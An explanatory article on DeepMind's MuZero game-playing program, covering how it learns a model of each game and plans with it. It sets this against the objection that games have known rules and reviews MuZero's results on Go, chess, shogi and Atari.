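# MuZero: superhuman play without given rules but with a given reward

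## The game analogy and the objection that games have known rules

MuZero is a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that plays Go, chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and 57 Atari 2600 video games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reported that MuZero matched the superhuman play of DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record on Atari. MuZero planned its moves using a model of each game that it had learned from playing, whereas AlphaZero had used the game's rules.

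People mostly cite MuZero when arguing about AI outside games. One side points out that programs trained on wins and losses overtook the best human players, and expects the same of AI trained on results in other fields. The other side replies that games are a special case because their rules are complete, known and fixed. Someone then brings up MuZero, which learned to play without being given the rules. Whether MuZero answers the objection depends on how earlier programs used the rules, which they did in several ways.

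### The reinforcement learning loop

Both programs learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts, gets a number back, and adjusts itself to increase the total it collects. For example, a robot stands in a corridor of five squares, with a charger on square 5. The corridor and the charger are its environment, which is everything the agent acts on. On each turn the robot receives an observation, here the number of the square it is on, and takes an action, left or right. The environment's dynamics are the way it changes in response. Going right from square 3 puts the robot on square 4, and going left from square 1 leaves it in place because there is a wall. After each action the environment also returns a reward, which is 1 if the robot reaches the charger and 0 otherwise. The run ends when the robot reaches the charger.

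A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. An untrained robot might go left or right with equal probability, while the best policy is always to go right. The value of a square is the total future reward the robot can expect from there, often with later rewards discounted so that they count for less. With a discount of 0.9 per step and the best policy, square 4 is worth 1, square 3 is worth 0.9, square 2 is worth 0.81 and square 1 is worth 0.729.

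The robot could learn all this by model-free learning, adjusting its values and its policy by trial and error after each run without ever predicting what "right" does. In model-based learning, the agent has a model that predicts the consequences of an action, so it can try out a plan before it moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the classical model as having two components, one that predicts the next state and one that predicts the reward. The reward can easily change while the effects of actions on the state stay the same. For example, if we move the charger to square 1, left and right still move the robot as before, but the best policy reverses.

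### AlphaZero and the argument from it

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search and learns by playing many games against itself. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. The search is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one simulated line at a time, favouring moves that look good or that it has little explored. To find the position that follows a move, it uses a simulator that runs the true rules. The search produces improved move probabilities, π, from which the program picks moves for both sides. At the end of the game, the rules give the result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the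 network to minimise (z − v)² − π · log p, plus a penalty on large weights, so the network learns to predict both the result and the search's move probabilities. A better network improves the next search, which produces better games for training.

AlphaZero learned chess without using any human games. Starting from random play, it overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours of training. The finished version played Stockfish in a hundred-game match, winning 28 games and drawing 72, while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

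The game analogy turns results like these into an argument about AI in general:

1. Game programs that learned only from the outcomes of their own play surpassed the best humans, and also surpassed programs that had started from human games.
2. They could do this because they trained on outcomes. A program that imitates experts is aiming at the experts' level, and a program that trains on winning has no such ceiling.
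3. Many tasks outside games have outcomes to train on too.
4. So AI systems trained on outcomes can surpass humans at those tasks.

The evidence for the opening premise is very strong. AlphaGo, which had studied human games, beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, when experts had thought such a win was at least ten years away, as Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play*. Its successor AlphaGo Zero studied no human games and beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, generalize from such results and predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman capabilities by learning mainly from experience. (David Silver led the work on AlphaZero and MuZero; Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning.) They also acknowledge a weakness in the argument, which Antonelli (2025) quotes in notes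 on the paper: earlier agents of this kind never got from simulation to reality, where simulation means "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards".

### The objection

According to the closed-rules objection, premise 2 leaves out half the reason that training on outcomes worked, which is that the training happened inside a closed system. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), "Games are a very, very unusual thing."

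*Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) disputes DeepMind's claim that its Go program started as a blank slate. Gary Marcus, a psychologist, argued that programmers had built in the rules, the board layout and the tree search, and that the program could not learn the rules of a new game for itself. To Marcus, success at Go, chess and shogi suggested that the same machinery might work for "perfect knowledge, two-player, zero-sum, deterministic, discrete games", but perhaps not for some other games. Marcus also predicted that DeepMind was "unlikely to achieve the same level of success" if it really took the human knowledge out. MuZero is only a partial test of that prediction, because it dropped the rules from its planning but kept the tree search.

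In *RLHF is just barely RL*, Andrej Karpathy (2024), a founding member of OpenAI, criticised the training of chatbots on human ratings and held up AlphaGo as an example of real reinforcement learning. Karpathy wrote that Go is a closed environment where "the reward function is cheap to evaluate and impossible to game", whereas summarising an article or telling a joke has no obvious objective reward. The same post says that whoever solves this reward problem would have a language model with a real chance of beating humans at open-ended problem solving. Karpathy therefore grants premise 2 but doubts that premise 3 is true yet. A 2025 reply to Sutton, reprinted by MarketNews, is harsher. It calls Go "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe", too simple and closed to tell us much about messy reality.

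Marcus and Karpathy are both talking about rules, but Marcus mainly means what the programmers put in, and Karpathy mainly means the score. Going through the parts of an actual rulebook helps show how one word covers so much.

### What the rules of Go contain

Go has several rule sets. Silver and colleagues scored AlphaZero's games with Tromp-Taylor rules, which fit in a small table and suit computers because they leave nothing to the players' judgement.

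| Kind of rule | What it says in Go | Its place in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| What a move does | A stone goes on a point. Opposing groups left with no adjacent empty point come off the board, and then any such groups of the player's own. | Dynamics |
| Which moves are legal | Any empty point will do, unless the result repeats an earlier position of the whole board. A pass is always legal. | Available actions |
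| When the game ends | After two passes in a row. | End of the run |
| How to score it | Each side counts its stones plus the empty areas that only its stones border. White adds a fixed compensation for moving second. The higher total wins. | Reward |

The bottom row is as much a rule as the others. How stones behave doesn't settle who is winning, although it can seem to. Suppose White leaves one hopeless stone deep inside Black's territory and both players pass. Human players would normally agree that the stone is dead and remove it before counting. Tromp-Taylor scoring leaves it there, so White gets a point for it, and the empty area around it borders both colours and counts for neither player. Black can therefore win under one convention and lose under the other with the same moves. Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo as a personal project, ran into a related bug. In Jang (2026), *Building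 AlphaGo from scratch*, a question about who controls a surrounded area prompts the remark that different rule sets score differently.

If the last sentence of the table were changed so that the lower total wins, captures would work as before, the same moves would be legal, and the game would end at the same moment, but nearly everything a strong player knows about good moves would be wrong. Marcus used this case, a game played to lose, as an example of a change that might require retraining the program from scratch. It is like moving the charger to the other end of the corridor. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists "game rules" and "a game scoring function" as separate inputs to AlphaGo Zero.

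### Three claims inside the objection

With the rulebook in pieces, the closed-rules objection turns out to contain three claims, and each could be true or false without the others.

The look-ahead claim is that an agent needs the rules in order to plan, because a search has to work out what would follow from each move it considers. AlphaZero used the rules for this. Schrittwieser and colleagues list three places where its search relied on them: to produce the position after each move, to determine which moves were available there, and to determine whether the game had ended. When a simulated line reached the end, the rules also supplied its score. DeepMind did not dispute the claim as a description of the field. The 2019 paper says that planning programs of this type all relied on known rules or an accurate simulator, and that this kept them out of robotics, industrial control and intelligent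 assistants. DeepMind's early Atari program also fitted the claim, since it had no game rules built in and, as Marcus noted, no tree search. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, doubted that a learned model could replace the rules. He told Quanta Magazine that there was a "huge difference" between a perfect model and a learned one, especially where reality is complex.

The simulation claim is about practice. Closed rules make a domain easy to simulate exactly, so an agent can play as many games as the available computing power allows. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training, or well over a thousand per second, according to figures in *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the games. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms,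 told Quanta that all the famous results came from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". Her simulated arms could pick up basic physics but missed the details of touch, so a task like screwing on a bottle cap still needed real bottles. The simulation claim is separate from the look-ahead claim, because an agent could know none of the rules and still train in a simulator that applies them perfectly.

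The scoring claim is that a game's rules decide who won. As Quanta's reporter wrote, "In games, you can win." AlphaZero's goal took three numbers to write down. A self-driving car's goal has to cover arriving promptly, obeying the law and weighing human life in uncertain situations, and nobody has a rulebook that combines these into a score. Domingos's cautionary example was Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot whose objective was to engage people. Racist insults proved to be the best way to do so, and Microsoft pulled it within a day. The result of a Go game is an externally fixed reward, meaning that something outside the agent computes it by a standard that neither the agent's learning nor its actions can change.

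Two ordinary examples show how different these claims are. In a drawing program, the effect of every brushstroke is known exactly and takes very little computation to simulate, but no rule determines which picture is good. In currency trading, nobody knows the rules of the market or can rerun a past day, but the account balance measures success to the penny. An advance on one of these problems may not help with the other.

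### Silver's case for MuZero

When *Nature* published the MuZero paper in December 2020, Silver presented the program as a step beyond settings with known rules. The real world is messy, he said in the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*, and "no-one gives us a rulebook for how it works", yet people manage to plan in it. To do the same, a program has to build its own understanding of the world and use it to look ahead. That understanding need not be accurate in every detail. Silver told Fortune that DeepMind was in effect telling the system to "make up your own internal fiction about how the world works", which was acceptable as long as the fiction led to something that matched reality in use. DeepMind's announcement, *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), gives the example that knowing an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modelling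 the pattern of the raindrops.

This is directed at the look-ahead claim, and at Bengio's doubt in particular. But a rulebook for how the world works covers only dynamics, the top row of the table, while the rulebook of Go also covers the bottom row, the reward. Describing the path to MuZero in SciLogs' *How an algorithm became superhuman at Go*, Silver says that the earlier programs had already achieved reward maximisation and that what remained was "a significant piece of knowledge: the rules themselves". His account implies that the reward was never the difficulty, which is true of Go because the scoring rule supplied it at the end of every game. Of the three things closed rules provide (a way to look ahead, unlimited faithful practice, and a verdict on who won), which does MuZero do without?

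## How MuZero learns a model and plans with it

MuZero looks ahead without the rules by replacing AlphaZero's simulator with a neural network that has learned from earlier games to predict the consequences of an action. The rest of its search is close to AlphaZero's, and it improves through the same cycle of searching, playing and training.

### The three functions

Schrittwieser and colleagues divide the network into three functions:

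- The representation function, s⁰ = h(observations), turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers inside the network.
- The dynamics function, (r, s′) = g(s, a), takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function, (p, v) = f(s), takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action and an estimate of the value.

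The prediction function f does the same job as AlphaZero's whole network, but takes a hidden state as input instead of a board. The representation function runs once at the start of each search. After that, the search can try any sequence of actions by applying the dynamics function g and f to hidden states, without playing the actions in the real game.

The input to h is the last 8 board positions in Go and shogi, and the last 100 in chess. Chess needs more because a game is drawn after fifty moves without progress, and a shorter history wouldn't show that such a draw was coming. In Atari, the input is the last 32 screens and the last 32 actions, since an action doesn't always have a visible effect. The output, the hidden state, is a stack of 256 grids. Each grid is the size of the board in board games and only 6 by 6 in Atari, where the input screens are 96 by 96. To apply g to a move in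 Go, the program adds a grid to the stack, with a 1 where the stone goes and 0 everywhere else.

A hidden state need not resemble the board or the screen. In the corridor example, with the charger on square 5, h could turn the robot's position into the number of steps left to the charger, so that square 2 becomes 3. Then g(3, right) = (0, 2), meaning no reward and two steps left, while g(1, right) = (1, 0), and f(3) gives "right" with a value of 0.81. A robot could plan perfectly with this model, which contains no square numbers and no picture of the corridor. Nobody designs MuZero's hidden states by hand. Training can settle on any numbers that lead to good predictions, so in the paper's words the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

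Most earlier learned models predicted the environment's true state or its next image. Schrittwieser and colleagues object that planning pixel by pixel takes too much computation, and that a model trained to reproduce images uses most of its capacity on detail that may not matter. For example, a bullet that covers only a few pixels in an Atari game may affect the outcome far more than the background that fills the screen. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) classes MuZero as a "planning-oriented" latent (hidden) world model.

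The dynamics function returns a single next state for each action, so it cannot represent a dice roll. Schrittwieser and colleagues left games of chance to later work.

### How the search works

For each move, the search runs 800 simulations in the board games and 50 in Atari. A simulation is one line of imagined actions starting from s⁰. For every action at every point in the tree, the program keeps a visit count N(a), an average value Q(a), the prior probability P(a) from f, the predicted reward, and the hidden state that the action leads to.

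A simulation begins with selection. Starting from the root, the program repeatedly takes the action with the highest score, until it comes to an action that the search hasn't tried yet. The score is

score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)) · [1.25 + log((N + 19,653) / 19,652)]

where N is the total number of visits so far at that point in the tree. Q(a) is high for actions that have turned out well. The rest is a bonus for actions that f rated highly and that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N(a) grows. This is why people call the score an upper confidence bound: an action gets credit for how good it might still turn out to be. The two constants, 1.25 and 19,652, set how much weight the prior has. The logarithm makes little difference in practice, as the paper's lead author points out in a plain-language account of the algorithm, *MuZero Intuition* (Schrittwieser, 2020). After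 800 visits the bracket has only risen from 1.25 to 1.29.

In the expansion step, the program calls g once on the untried action to get a reward and a new hidden state, then calls f once on that state to get a policy and a value. It stores the results so that later simulations passing through the same point can reuse them.

The last stage is backup. For each action on the line, the program adds up the predicted rewards from that action onward, plus the value v at the end, discounting each by how far off it is:

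G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵐ⁻¹rₘ + γᵐv

Here m is the number of actions from that one to the end of the line and γ is the discount. The program then averages G into the action's Q and adds 1 to its visit count. In a two-player game it also flips the sign according to whose turn it is, because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

Silver and colleagues explained in the AlphaZero paper that when a search averages many evaluations from an imperfect network, their errors tend to cancel. Conventional chess programs instead back up the single best line for each side, which can carry the largest error straight to the root. MuZero needs averaging more than AlphaZero did, because its imagined positions can be wrong as well as its evaluations.

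Adding Q to the bonus only makes sense if they are of similar size, but among Atari games, a player can score at most 21 points in Pong and over a million in Atlantis. MuZero therefore rescales every Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far. If these are 40 and 60, a Q of 55 becomes 0.75. Schrittwieser and colleagues chose not to supply each game's maximum score because that would have built in knowledge of the particular game.

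### A small search by hand

Suppose an Atari-like game has three actions: left, right and fire. For simplicity, rewards are not discounted, and all total rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the values need no rescaling. At the root, f gives a value of 0.4 and priors of 0.5 for left, 0.4 for right and 0.1 for fire.

DeepMind's pseudocode, which the GitHub user ipsec reposted as *MuZero pseudocode*, counts the evaluation of the root as one visit, so N starts at 1. An untried action has a Q of 0. In the first simulation, each action's score is therefore 1.25 times its prior.

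| Simulation | Score: left | Score: right | Score: fire | Line followed | Total for the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.125 | left | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.642 | 0.707 | 0.177 | right | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.741 | 1.033 | 0.217 | right, fire | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.825 | 1.083 | 0.250 | right, fire, left | 0.6 |

In the first simulation, the program tries left, because f gave it the highest probability, and finds a value of 0.2. In the second simulation N is 2, so left scores 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.25 × √2 / 2 = 0.642. Right has no visits yet and scores 0.4 × 1.25 × √2 = 0.707, so the program tries it and finds a value of 0.6.

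The third simulation selects right again. The search has already expanded right, so the line continues one action further. Suppose f gives fire a high probability there, and the search selects it. The dynamics function predicts a reward of 0.3 for firing, and f predicts a value of 0.6 afterwards, so the line is worth 0.9. The Q for right is now the average of 0.6 and 0.9, which is 0.75. The fourth simulation follows the same two actions and adds a third, which brings no reward and leads to a value of 0.3. That line is worth 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, which brings the Q for right to 0.7.

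The search has now tried left once, right three times and fire not at all, so its policy π, the share of visits to each action, is 0.25, 0.75 and 0. The network initially gave left the highest probability, but after four simulations right has the largest share. The search also returns a value for the root, ν, of 0.54, which is the average of all the values it found, including the original 0.4.

When the program is generating games for training, it then usually picks its action in the real game at random, in proportion to the visits, so here it would go right 75% of the time. In Atari, it favors the most-visited action more strongly as training goes on, by raising the visit counts to a power before comparing them. A power of 2 turns odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1, and a power of 4, which MuZero uses in the last quarter of training, turns them into 81 to 1. The program also mixes random noise into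 the priors at the root, with a weight of 25%, so that it occasionally tries an action like fire even if f gives it a prior near zero.

### Training on recorded play

MuZero stores the observations, actions and rewards from each game it plays, along with the policy π and value ν that the search returned at each step. To train the network, the program picks a step from a stored game and unrolls the model from there, using the actions that followed in that game.

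Say it picks step 100 of an Atari game. The representation function turns the screens up to step 100 into s⁰. The program then applies g five times, using the five actions it actually played, to get s¹ through s⁵. It doesn't feed in the screens from steps 101 to 105, so the model has to work out where those actions lead. At each of the six hidden states f predicts a policy and a value, and each use of g predicts a reward. Training compares all these predictions with targets from the matching steps of the recording. In the final form of the paper, which Schrittwieser and colleagues published in *Nature*, the full loss for a starting step t is

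loss = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) + Σₖ₌₀ᴷ ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + Σₖ₌₁ᴷ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + c‖θ‖²

with K = 5. The first three terms measure the errors in policy, value and reward, and the last is a penalty on large weights like AlphaZero's. The reward sum starts at k = 1 because no action has happened yet at s⁰. No term compares a hidden state with a screen or a board. If the value predicted at s⁵ is wrong, the correction passes back through all five uses of g and into h, so the three functions learn together.

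The reward target u is simply the reward that the environment returned.

The value target z combines real rewards with an estimate. An Atari game can last half an hour, and waiting for the end would make for slow and noisy learning, so MuZero adds up the rewards over the next n steps and then uses the search's value for the position it had reached:

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

For example, if n = 3, the rewards are 0, 0 and 10, the discount is 0.997 and the search value three steps on is 50, then the target is 0 + 0 + 0.997² × 10 + 0.997³ × 50 = 9.94 + 49.55, or about 59.5. MuZero used n = 10 for Atari. Very different scores cause trouble here, as they do in the search, so for Atari the program first shrinks the targets roughly to their square roots (9,999 becomes about 109). The network then spreads probability over whole numbers instead of outputting a single figure, so a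 shrunken target of 3.7 becomes a 30% weight on 3 and a 70% weight on 4. Schrittwieser explained to a reader of *MuZero Intuition* that this keeps the size of the corrections independent of the size of the score.

Board games are simpler because players score no points during play. DeepMind therefore dropped the reward loss and used the final result (−1, 0 or +1) as the value target at every step, as in AlphaZero. The model learns about the outcome of a game of Go only through this value target.

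The policy target is the search's π. In the example above, π was (0.25, 0.75, 0) and the network's own policy was (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The policy loss, −π · log p, starts at 0.86 and would fall to 0.56 if the network matched the search exactly. Next time, f would favour the action "right" from the start, and the search could use its simulations to look further down that line.

The network learns from a search that relied on the network, which can look circular. When another reader raised this with Schrittwieser, he agreed that the search depends on the network, but replied that combining many value estimates in a search gives a better policy than the network's first guess. This has a mathematical basis in policy improvement steps, which *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) defines as steps that turn a policy into one at least as good in every situation, provided the values they use are exact.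 With approximate values, a policy can score better in the search without being better in the real environment.

MuZero generates its own training material, which stays tied to the game because MuZero plays the moves it has planned and records the real reward, or in board games the real result. If the model wrongly predicts that firing earns points, the search will favour firing, the program will fire, and the recording will show no points. The next round of training then corrects the prediction.

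### Why five steps is not a limit on search depth

K = 5 is the length of the unroll in training, and it doesn't limit how many moves ahead MuZero can look. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and returns another of the same kind, so a search can apply it any number of times. The search in the worked example was already three actions deep after four simulations.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained small versions of MuZero with the usual five-step unroll. In 9×9 Go and in Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row, they report an average tree depth of about 15 moves for searches of 400 simulations and about 30 for searches of more than 10,000. Researchers can also limit the search depth, but that setting is separate from the unroll length. Hamrick and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*,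 measured how much deep search helps by stopping the search at a chosen depth and using the network's value there.

K also does not limit how far ahead the values reach. In Go, the value target for an opening move is the result of the game, perhaps two hundred moves later.

K limits how many steps ahead training checks the model. Training has no target for the sixth use of g in a row, so deeper predictions are not guaranteed to be accurate, and Guei and colleagues found that errors do grow with depth. In Go, however, the network's estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averages over 15 or 30 steps were much more accurate than single deep values, which fits Silver and colleagues' argument for averaging. The programs kept getting stronger with larger searches in Go and Gomoku. In the Atari games Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, they got worse once a search ran to thousands of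 simulations, probably because the errors had accumulated.

DeepMind trained MuZero's model by unrolling it for several steps, although the search can chain single steps together. In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) compared one-step and five-step models on recorded Atari games. With a full search choosing the actions, the median normalised score was 137% for the one-step model and 170% for the five-step model. The five-step model did better even when the program looked only one step ahead and took the action with the highest value, scoring 159% against 105%. They suspect that having to predict five steps forces the network to build better hidden states in general.

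### What replaced the rules inside the search

An appendix to the MuZero paper explains what took over each job that the rules had done in AlphaZero's search.

| Job | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the position after a move | A simulator applies the move to the board. | g computes a new hidden state. |
| Ruling out illegal moves inside the tree | The simulator lists the legal moves, and the search gives all others a probability of zero. | f has learned to give illegal moves very low probabilities. |
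| Handling the end of the game inside the tree | The search stops at a final position and uses the true result. | The search can carry on past the end, and always uses the value from f. |

MuZero learns which moves are legal as a by-product of learning which moves are good. At the root of each search, which represents a real position, the environment supplies the list of legal moves. Illegal moves therefore get no visits there, and their share of the policy target is always zero. Because f trains on those targets at every step of the unroll, it soon assigns illegal moves almost no probability. Below the root, the search doesn't filter out illegal moves. In chess, MuZero's policy covers 4,672 possible moves, most of them illegal in any given position, and every node below the root has a branch for each. The search ignores nearly all of these branches because their priors are tiny.

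MuZero may not need even the filter on illegal moves at the root. When a reader asked about tasks whose legal moves are hard to describe neatly, such as producing language, Schrittwieser answered that MuZero can work with or without the filter, since a program that is free to make illegal moves will learn that they lead to low values. This assumes that the environment responds to an illegal move with a bad outcome.

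During training, if a recorded game ends before the five-step unroll does, MuZero treats the final position as absorbing, meaning that further moves change nothing. The network should then keep predicting the same value however far a search continues past the end of the game.

Guei and colleagues checked whether this works by drawing out a search tree in Gomoku. The tree contained impossible positions. In some, a player had put a stone on an occupied point. In one, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the predicted value still had Black winning. They then ran the model for 100 steps past the end of each of 500 games and found that the values stayed close to the true result for about 10 steps before going wrong. Impossible positions took up more of the tree near the end of a game and in larger searches, when fewer real moves were left to explore. The learned substitute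 was therefore good enough for normal play, although it isn't equivalent to detecting that the game is over.

AlphaZero's search uses the true score when it reaches the end of a game. MuZero's search uses only predicted rewards and values, even for finished games, so learned predictions replace even the scoring rule inside the search. But the prediction function f could learn to predict who wins only because each real game ended with a result determined by the rules.

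### Reanalyze

The policy targets in a recorded game become outdated as the network improves. Each target came from a search with an older, weaker network, and a search with the current network would probably produce a better one. MuZero Reanalyze, a variant in the original paper, goes back to old recordings and runs the search again with the latest network.

Suppose the earlier example came from an old recording in which the search gave the most weight to moving right, with π = (0.25, 0.75, 0). A later network might have learned that firing at once is stronger, and a new search might return (0.05, 0.15, 0.80), which becomes the new policy target even though MuZero never replayed the position and fired. The value target can improve too. The rewards of 0, 0 and 10 from the earlier calculation stay the same, but if a newer copy of the network estimates the value of the position three steps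 on at 56 instead of 50, the target rises from 59.5 to 65.4.

Reanalyze computes a new target each time it returns to a recorded step, whereas ordinary experience replay, a standard technique, trains on the same step several times with the same target. In the 2019 version, fresh searches supplied the policy target for 80% of training updates. DeepMind also drew 20 times as many training samples from each recorded position, shortened n from 10 steps to 5, and gave the value loss a quarter of its usual weight to prevent overfitting.

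A weaker player chose the actions in old recordings. This doesn't harm the policy target, because the new search considers all the actions from a position, whichever one the old player took. The value target is more vulnerable, because it adds up rewards that followed from the old player's choices. In their 2021 paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues tried training on the new search's value alone, without those rewards. This did somewhat worse, with a median Atari score of 115% of the human level, compared with 127% when the rewards were included, so the real rewards helped even when they came from outdated play.

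In the same paper, which spells the method "Reanalyse", the share of reanalysed data can be set anywhere from 0% to 100%. At 0% the program learns only from new games, while at 100% it plays no games and learns only from a fixed set of recordings, which could come from another program or from people. DeepMind called the 100% version MuZero Unplugged. Trained on recordings of an older program playing 46 Atari games, it matched or beat that program in 44 of them.

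MuZero Unplugged learned from recordings that included the reward for every step, with no simulator to practise in and no rules to plan with. Reanalysing can't change the observations, actions or rewards in a recording, because that would require returning the environment to an earlier moment and playing on from there, which Schrittwieser notes is impossible in the real world. If the recordings never show a certain action in a certain kind of situation, the model can't learn what reward it brings, and the search has to plan with a guess.

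## What MuZero achieved and what it was still given

DeepMind compared MuZero with AlphaZero to test whether a learned model could replace the real rules, which AlphaZero used for planning. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a separate MuZero for a million steps on each of Go, chess and shogi, then played each one against AlphaZero, with both sides using 800 simulations per move. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it in Go.

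MuZero did this in Go with less computation per position, using 16 residual blocks (a standard unit of deep networks) for each new position in its search, compared with 20 in AlphaZero. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero may be reusing computation stored in its search tree. Its dynamics function starts from a hidden state computed in earlier steps, while AlphaZero's network processes every board position from scratch.

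### The Atari record

Researchers usually compare Atari results as human-normalised scores, on which random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%:

normalised score = (program − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, for example, random play scored 1.7 points, the human tester scored 30.5 and MuZero averaged 864, which gives MuZero a human-normalized score of 2,999%. In Pong, MuZero's perfect score of 21 gives only 118%.

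After 20 billion frames of training on each game, MuZero had a median of 2,041% and a mean of 4,999% across the 57 games. The mean is higher because of a few very high scores, such as 28,487% in Time Pilot. MuZero beat the human tester in 51 games and scored zero in one of the other six, Montezuma's Revenge. The previous record holder, R2D2, had a median of 1,921% and a mean of 4,025% after 37.5 billion frames, and MuZero beat it in 42 games.

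Earlier programs, including the model-free R2D2, had already played Atari games without being given the rules. MuZero's Atari record was new because it showed that a program planning with a learned model could win at games full of visual detail. SimPLe, the best earlier program of that kind, scored lower than MuZero in all 36 games for which it had scores.

The standard Atari simulator is deterministic, so a program could in principle memorise a winning sequence of button presses. To guard against this, DeepMind averaged 1,000 runs per game, each beginning with a random number of idle steps, and separately tested MuZero from positions taken from expert human play. It beat the human tester in 51 games from those positions too. In their 2021 paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues also tried a version in which the simulator ignores the chosen action a quarter of the time and repeats the previous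 one. MuZero's median score after 200 million frames fell only from 742% to 693%.

### What the search contributed

DeepMind also varied the amount of planning, because a program with a good model could still get most of its strength from its policy network.

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero to play Go with searches of about a tenth of a second, then changed only the finished program's thinking time. They report that with 50 seconds per move it gained more than 1,000 Elo, which they compare to the gap between a strong amateur and the strongest professional. (On the Elo rating scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 1,000 means winning about 997 games in 1,000.) AlphaZero, which searched with the true simulator, improved along almost the same curve.

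The best evidence against the look-ahead claim comes from Go. If errors in the learned model had accumulated, longer searches should have helped MuZero less than they helped AlphaZero, which used a perfect model. Bengio had expected a huge difference between a perfect model and a learned one, but no such difference appeared, even in searches hundreds of times longer than those in training.

Planning during play mattered much less in Atari than in Go. MuZero had trained with 50 simulations per move. Its average score rose slightly as the number of simulations increased to about 100, then levelled off, and declined a little in much longer searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues think the model is probably less accurate in Atari than in Go. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which means following the policy network's first choice. By the end of training, the network had apparently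 learned most of what the search could contribute.

Search mattered more while the network was still learning. DeepMind trained several copies of MuZero on Ms. Pac-Man with different numbers of simulations per move, and the copies that searched more learned faster and reached higher final scores. Even with six simulations per move, too few to try each of the game's eight actions once, MuZero learned an effective policy. The team also trained a network of the same size by Q-learning, a model-free method that estimates the value of each action directly. This network matched R2D2's final score, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and its final score was far lower than MuZero's.

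### Learned-model agents up to 2026

In 2021 DeepMind changed the network's design and training procedure, which raised the median at 200 million frames from 693% to 1,006%. Since then, much of the work has been on new kinds of task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an August 2026 survey, describes MuZero as "no longer only a game-playing algorithm" and places it in a larger family of systems that plan with learned models. LightZero, a 2023 toolkit, lets researchers compare these systems on the same tasks, and *EfficientZero V2* (2024) applied the approach to discrete and continuous control with limited data.

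*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) introduced COMET, a recent member of the MuZero family. MuZero packs a whole image into one hidden state, where a small but important object can get lost. COMET first divides the image into objects, then predicts how an action will affect each one, giving more weight to objects that seem relevant to the decision. Its eight test tasks included lifting a block with a simulated robot arm and defending a position in a shooting game. On average it scored higher than rival programs early in training, so its advance is mainly that it learns faster. The environment still supplies the reward, as it did for MuZero.

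### What DeepMind supplied

MuZero learned inside a set-up that its designers had built, and the set-up provided a good deal.

| Item | Board games | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Recent positions, laid out on a grid the size of the board | Recent screens and actions |
| Form of an action | Grids marking the move | One of 18 joystick and button actions |
| Legal moves | A list for the real position | The game's fixed controls |
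| End of the game | A signal | A signal, or a 30-minute limit |
| Players | Two, taking turns, with opposite interests | One |
| Restarts | A new game whenever one ends | The same |
| Practice | Exact simulation, with 1,000 chips for self-play | Exact simulation, with 32 chips for play |
| Reward | −1, 0 or +1 at the end | Points after each action |

The format of an action contains some information about the rules. For a chess move, MuZero's dynamics function received eight grids. One showed where the piece came from, two described its destination, and five covered promotion to a queen, rook, bishop or knight, or no promotion. For shogi there were eleven, including one for each of the seven types of captured piece that a player can put back on the board. Someone who saw only these formats could work out that chess pieces promote and that shogi players reuse captured pieces, but not how any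 piece moves. DeepMind's engineers also used a rule when they gave the chess program a longer history so that it could predict draws.

MuZero did not have to discover that the players have opposite interests either, because the search's sign flip between turns builds that in.

Practice took by far the most computing power. For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 of Google's AI chips to play games and 16 to train the network on them.

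### Which rules did MuZero go without?

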